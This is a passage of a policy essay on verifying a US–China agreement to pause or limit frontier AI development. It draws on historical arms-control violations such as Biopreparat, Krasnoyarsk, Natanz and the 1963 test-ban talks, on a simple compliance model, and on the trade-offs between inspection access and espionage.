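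The formula also assumes that China could not return to full speed before the United States did. If China were ready to restart immediately and American developers still needed six months, China could expel the inspectors, put its declared chips back to work and gain six months without hiding anything. If the countries had started level and a three-month lead was decisive, that would be more than enough. To discourage China from doing this, the United States would need to keep its own chips and researchers ready. But Tom Davidson has called large amounts of computing power held back from AI research "dry tinder", because both countries could quickly redirect it to a race if the agreement collapsed.

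China would have less time to detect cheating than the United States would. A secret American project of the same relative size would begin eight months ahead, so it would need only four more months of progress to reach a one-year lead. China would have 18 months to find it. If the United States first widened its lead, as McGuire wants, it could tolerate slower detection of Chinese cheating, but China would have even less time to detect American cheating.

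### How long past violations stayed hidden

Eighteen months would have been far too short for the Soviet biological weapons program, the case most favorable to hawks. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and soon afterward set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian drug and vaccine organization that secretly developed biological weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, but the Soviet government blamed tainted meat. Western governments suspected a violation but learned how large the program was only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain. A secret AI project that lasted 15 years would succeed in every case in the table.

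Biopreparat also weakens the argument that large projects leak. The Soviet program employed tens of thousands of people, while the published credits for a frontier AI model list hundreds. However, the convention had no inspectors, and nobody counted the equipment. A laboratory that grows bacteria also needs far less electricity than a large data center.

American satellites did much better with the Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only at the edges of each country, facing outward, because a radar deep inside a country could help direct a missile defense. In 1983 the United States spotted a huge one under construction in the middle of Siberia. It had detected the radar in time, but six years of argument followed. The Soviets insisted that the radar was for tracking objects in space, did not admit the violation until 1989,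 and never finished building it. Critics such as the Heritage Foundation considered the radar one of the most serious violations, while others doubted that it would have helped much in shooting down American missiles.

Iran's nuclear program provides evidence for both sides. In 2002 an exile group revealed that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, before the plant began operating. International inspectors then learned that Iran had been working on enrichment in secret for 18 years. Iran built a second plant, Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom. American, British and French intelligence agencies found it, and their governments exposed it in September 2009, more than two years before it began enriching uranium.

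In these cases, large construction projects were easier to detect than research. A hidden data center is more like Natanz, while a few researchers looking for a better algorithm are more like the early work on enrichment. But the known cases can't show how often cheating succeeds, because they leave out the programs that were never found.

### When more inspection produces more doubt

More access would presumably help inspectors find cheating sooner, but in the War on the Rocks essay, Daley warns that it could also make an agreement harder to reach. Inspectors who receive regular reports on chip use might work out how often a company runs experiments, how reliable its chips are and, with data on hiring and electricity, when it will release its next model. Better AI would let them infer more from the same reports, including old ones they had kept.

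The inspected government would therefore provide less data, leaving inspectors less certain that it was complying. Opponents at home would cite this uncertainty to demand a stricter standard, which inspectors could meet only with more access. That would make the inspected government more worried about spying, and it would again provide less data.

Daley builds on three pieces of research. Coe and Vaynman explain why governments rarely accept arms control even when it would save both sides money. An agreement has to reveal enough to deter cheating but not so much that the other side can exploit what it learns. In simplified form, their model says that a government will comply if:

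yearly chance that cheating comes to light × value of the agreement ≥ yearly chance of success × gain from success − cost of trying

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agreement is worth 10 to the government, and that cheating costs it 1 a year, has a 10 percent chance of succeeding each year and would gain it 50 if it succeeded. To deter cheating, monitoring must then have at least a 40 percent chance of detecting it each year. If success would gain the government 90, that chance must be at least 80 percent. Monitoring therefore has to be much better when a small lead could be decisive.

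Coe and Vaynman find that if inspectors learned only whether the other country was cheating, some agreement would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the inspecting country would discover any cheating at once and be no worse off than without an agreement. This result may not apply as well to a halt in AI development, because a country that has stopped its own research needs time to restart.

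In practice, inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying. Iraq concealed most of its biological weapons program until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. By 1996 it had suspended its weapons programs, but it still obstructed inspections of Saddam's palaces and security service because the United States was trying to overthrow him and could use what inspectors saw. The CIA had penetrated inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

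In the INF negotiations, the United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realized that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. Under the final approach, a sensor at a Soviet missile factory showed whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. American officials knew that the Soviets could still hide some violations. Daley wants AI monitoring to work similarly, with equipment that reveals only whether a country is complying and lets that country check what the inspectors collected. Daley acknowledges that nobody has shown this would work against a determined government.

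*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines which technologies make this trade-off worst. It rates 24 military technologies on how easily an outsider could distinguish military from civilian uses, and on how widely armed forces and industry used each one. Inspectors must look more closely when the uses are hard to tell apart, and they see more unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used. Governments failed to agree on limits for almost every technology with both problems, including drones and cyber weapons. They had more success limiting long-range missiles, which look unlike most civilian equipment and have few other uses.

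AI chips have both problems, since someone may train a forbidden model in the same data center that serves customers and intelligence agencies. But large data centers are much easier to find than cyber weapons.

Gallagher (1990), in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, found that countries agree on verification when the main people involved want an arms control agreement and think the burden of checking it is tolerable. People who do not want an agreement exploit the difficulties of verification to block it.

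In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three visits a year, and the United States wanted seven. Suppose there were 70 ambiguous tremors a year and one was a secret test. Inspectors who chose sites at random would have a 4 percent chance of finding it with three visits and 10 percent with seven. In practice, they would have visited the most suspicious sites first, but neither government could use science to determine what chance of detection was enough.

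The talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty signed later that year allowed underground tests. Opponents of the ban had also warned that a cheater could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was physically possible, but supporters replied that it would be difficult to do in secret. Daley expects a similar argument over AI, with some objections identifying real defects and others serving mainly to prevent an agreement.

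Daley recommends that American and Chinese specialists test monitoring equipment together before their governments settle on negotiating positions. Scientists did this for the later nuclear test ban, but it took them two decades. Joint testing for AI would have to work in much shorter rounds, and Daley expects it to slow the cycle of suspicion but not end it.

### Hidden projects without an agreement

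Rejecting an agreement would not prevent secret AI projects. China could build one today without breaking any promise to the United States, and American officials would have no right to inspect it. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the owners of hundreds of thousands to millions of AI chips can't be identified from public records. Under an agreement, finding a large undeclared stock of chips would be enough to establish a violation, whatever they were used for, while without one, American intelligence agencies would still have to work out the chips' purpose.

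Hawks can still reply that a hidden project matters less while American developers are racing too. An agreement makes such a project easier to find but more harmful if it stays hidden. It could also make American officials complacent, or reluctant to accuse China for fear of ending the agreement. A treaty could reduce that reluctance by setting the consequences of a violation in advance, such as more inspections or the loss of access to markets, as Daley suggests.

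The comparison therefore depends on how dangerous an open race would be. The nuclear powers' experience after 1963 shows how large such a race can become. The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many secret tests they might miss, and they then conducted more than a thousand legal ones underground. Someone who thinks an AI race could easily end in catastrophe might accept quite a large chance of undetected cheating, while someone who thinks the race carries little risk has no reason to accept even a small one.

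The two governments could also begin with an agreement that risks less. In Daley's sample agreement, each country declares its largest training runs and allows monitoring of them, but neither has to stop training. If one country hid a run, the other would get less warning but would not have given up its own research, so such an agreement could tolerate much more cheating than a halt could. It would appeal to both only if neither expected a small lead to become permanent, and it would not prevent either from building a dangerous model.
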